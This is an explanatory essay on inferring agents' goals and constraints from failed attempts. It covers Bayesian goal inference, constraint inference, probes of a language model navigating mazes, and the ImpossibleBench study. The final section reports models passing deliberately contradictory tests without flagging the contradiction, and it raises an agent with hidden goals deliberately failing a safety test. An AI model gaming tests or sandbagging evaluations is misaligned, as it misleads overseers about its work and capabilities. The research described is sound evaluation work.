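An observer can sometimes infer an agent's goal from a failed attempt, without changing the environment. Infants of 18 months will help an adult after seeing the adult's plan fail, which suggests they can tell what the adult was trying to do. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) set out to give machines the same ability in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*.

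In one example, an agent moves around a grid with locked doors, keys and gems. It needs two more keys to reach a blue gem, but it uses its first key on a door that brings it closer and gets stuck. Some earlier methods assumed that an agent could always reach its goal, so they couldn't infer a goal from this kind of failure.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead model an agent that plans only a little way ahead. It searches through sequences of actions until it uses up a limited budget, then follows the most promising partial plan. It plans again when it reaches the end of that plan or when something unexpected happens. The budget varies at random, and the search is partly random. This agent can walk into a dead end while trying to get the gem.

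The observer infers the agent's goal from its moves. It starts with many guesses, each with a possible goal and a partial plan for reaching it. After each move, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move and extends any plan that has run out. It occasionally discards unlikely guesses, but it can bring back a goal that looks likely again.

Suppose an agent with a short planning horizon would open the first door 60% of the time if it wanted the blue gem and 5% of the time if it wanted the red one. If an observer initially thought both goals equally likely, seeing the agent open the door would make the blue gem 12 times as likely as the red one to be its goal. An observer who assumed perfect planning would conclude that the agent didn't want the blue gem, because a perfect planner who wanted it would have collected the other keys first.

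In their tests, this method inferred goals accurately from many successful and failed attempts, often with far less computation than the standard method they compared it with. One of the researchers notes in a comment on *Focus* that the model separates competence from effort. An agent with a good sense of which plans are promising that searches only briefly could end up at the same locked door as an agent with a poor sense that searches for a long time.

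The method chooses among goals, so it would assign a goal even to something that moved at random. Testing whether there is any goal at all requires adding a random mover to the list of possibilities. If an agent that wanted the blue gem would make each of five observed moves with probability 0.8, it would make all five with probability 0.33. Something that picked one of four directions at random would do so with probability 0.001. The observed moves are therefore more than 300 times as likely from an agent that wanted the gem as from a random mover, even though the agent never gets the gem.

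Other agents make failures harder to interpret. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one walks away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing its rival. To decide which, an observer would have to consider what each mouse believes about the other, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

### Inferring a hidden constraint

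If we already know what an agent wants, we can also use its behaviour to work out what stops it from reaching that goal more easily. Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry published a method for this in 2020, in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Their method starts by predicting how the agent would behave without any hidden constraint. It assumes that the agent usually takes good routes but sometimes takes worse ones, and that the probability of a route falls exponentially as its reward falls. It then looks for routes that the agent should often have taken but never did. It considers constraints that would rule out such routes but still allow everything the agent did, and picks the one that makes the agent's behaviour most likely. It adds this constraint, recalculates its predictions and repeats until further constraints make little difference.

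For example, suppose a mouse can reach its cheese by routes of two, three or four steps, and each step costs 1. Without a constraint, the method predicts the mouse will take the short route 67% of the time, the middle one 24% and the long one 9%. But in ten trips, the mouse takes the middle route seven times, the long one three times and the short one never. If the short route is closed, the method predicts 73% for the middle route and 27% for the long one, close to the observed 70% and 30%. The observed trips are more than 50,000 times as likely under this assumption as they are with all three routes open.

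If a mouse takes a long route instead of a short one, this could be good evidence that an invisible pane of glass blocks the short route, but only if the mouse knows about that route and has no reason to dislike it. Someone who is free to invent both goals and constraints can explain any behaviour. If a mouse always goes left, for example, they could say that it wants the cheese on the right and something is blocking the right-hand passage. An experimenter should therefore check the passage, or clear it and see whether the mouse changes its route.

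The method also needs some successful routes to learn from. If the mouse never gets any cheese, the method can't distinguish a barrier on every route from a single barrier around the cheese, because there are no successful trips in either case.

### Comparing behaviour with internal maps

Even when nothing is blocking an agent, it may take a wrong turn because it has misunderstood its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues tried to distinguish such mistakes from a lack of goal-directedness by looking inside GPT-OSS-20B, the language model they tested in mazes. The model received the whole grid as text, including the walls and the goal, and chose one step at a time.

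They first varied the grids to see whether the model's behaviour depended on the goal. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance. In another test, a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, the model picked up the key in only 17% of runs. The drop suggests that the model usually fetched the key because it needed to open the door, though three-quarters of its mistakes in the runs without the door were moves towards the useless key.

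To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probe was right about 70% to 75% of the time. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their real positions, but was much less accurate about walls. For each step, they then calculated which moves would have been best if the probe's map had been correct.

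On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the map. The share was 88% in grids with few walls but only 37% in the most maze-like ones. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

The 58% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random move would be right on the map. In an open grid, two of the four moves often bring the model closer to the goal, so a random move could be right about half the time. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the map. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this is because they reduced a blurred map to one position each for the model and the goal. The fit improved when they allowed several positions, but extra positions also make it easier for any move to fit.

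Other probes detected signs of planning. Just before the model began its written reasoning, probes could predict its next move 42% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and its next five moves exactly 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. After the reasoning, accuracy for the next move rose to 66%, while the accuracy of the map fell from 75% to 60%.

None of this proves that the model uses the information the probes find. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. Its choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the positions they had probed, had no effect. The probes make it more plausible that the model was pursuing the goal with a poor map, but it would be much stronger evidence if altering the map changed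 the route to match.

### Tasks with no legitimate solution

Researchers can also give an agent a task they know is impossible and watch how it fails. Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini did this in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) by changing the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. No program could both follow the instructions and pass the tests, so a model that passed must have broken the instructions.

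Leading models of 2025 often passed these impossible tests instead of reporting the contradiction, and more capable models tended to pass more often. When Zhong and colleagues gave the models an explicit way to stop and ask for human help, some used it and passed far fewer of the tests. So whether a model reports the contradiction can depend partly on whether it is given an explicit way to do so. A model that fails the tests hasn't necessarily reported the contradiction either, since it may have run out of attempts.

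A model that passes an impossible test has failed at the task as written, but its behaviour is fairly good evidence that it is optimising for something. With the legitimate route closed, it found another way to get the tests to pass, much as the rats switched to Path 3. Passing the tests may be closer to its real goal than following the instructions. The evidence isn't conclusive, because training could instead have given it a habit of taking shortcuts even when they don't help.

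Persistence is weaker evidence. The computer-use agent that kept scrolling to find a 46-year-old YouTube video may have been determined or stuck in a loop, as may a model that keeps rebuilding a fallen tower. Giving up is just as ambiguous, because stopping can be the sensible choice and, as Arghal and colleagues point out, an agent with hidden goals might deliberately fail a safety test.

We can learn more by changing the situation while the agent is still trying. If someone tells it that the task no longer matters, an agent that was pursuing the task should stop, while one stuck in a loop may carry on. If the task becomes possible, an agent that was pursuing it should take the opportunity. For example, an experimenter could add a video with the requested date to the results while the agent is scrolling. If the agent opens it, this suggests that it had been searching. If it scrolls past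 a video it can clearly see, it was probably just repeating itself.
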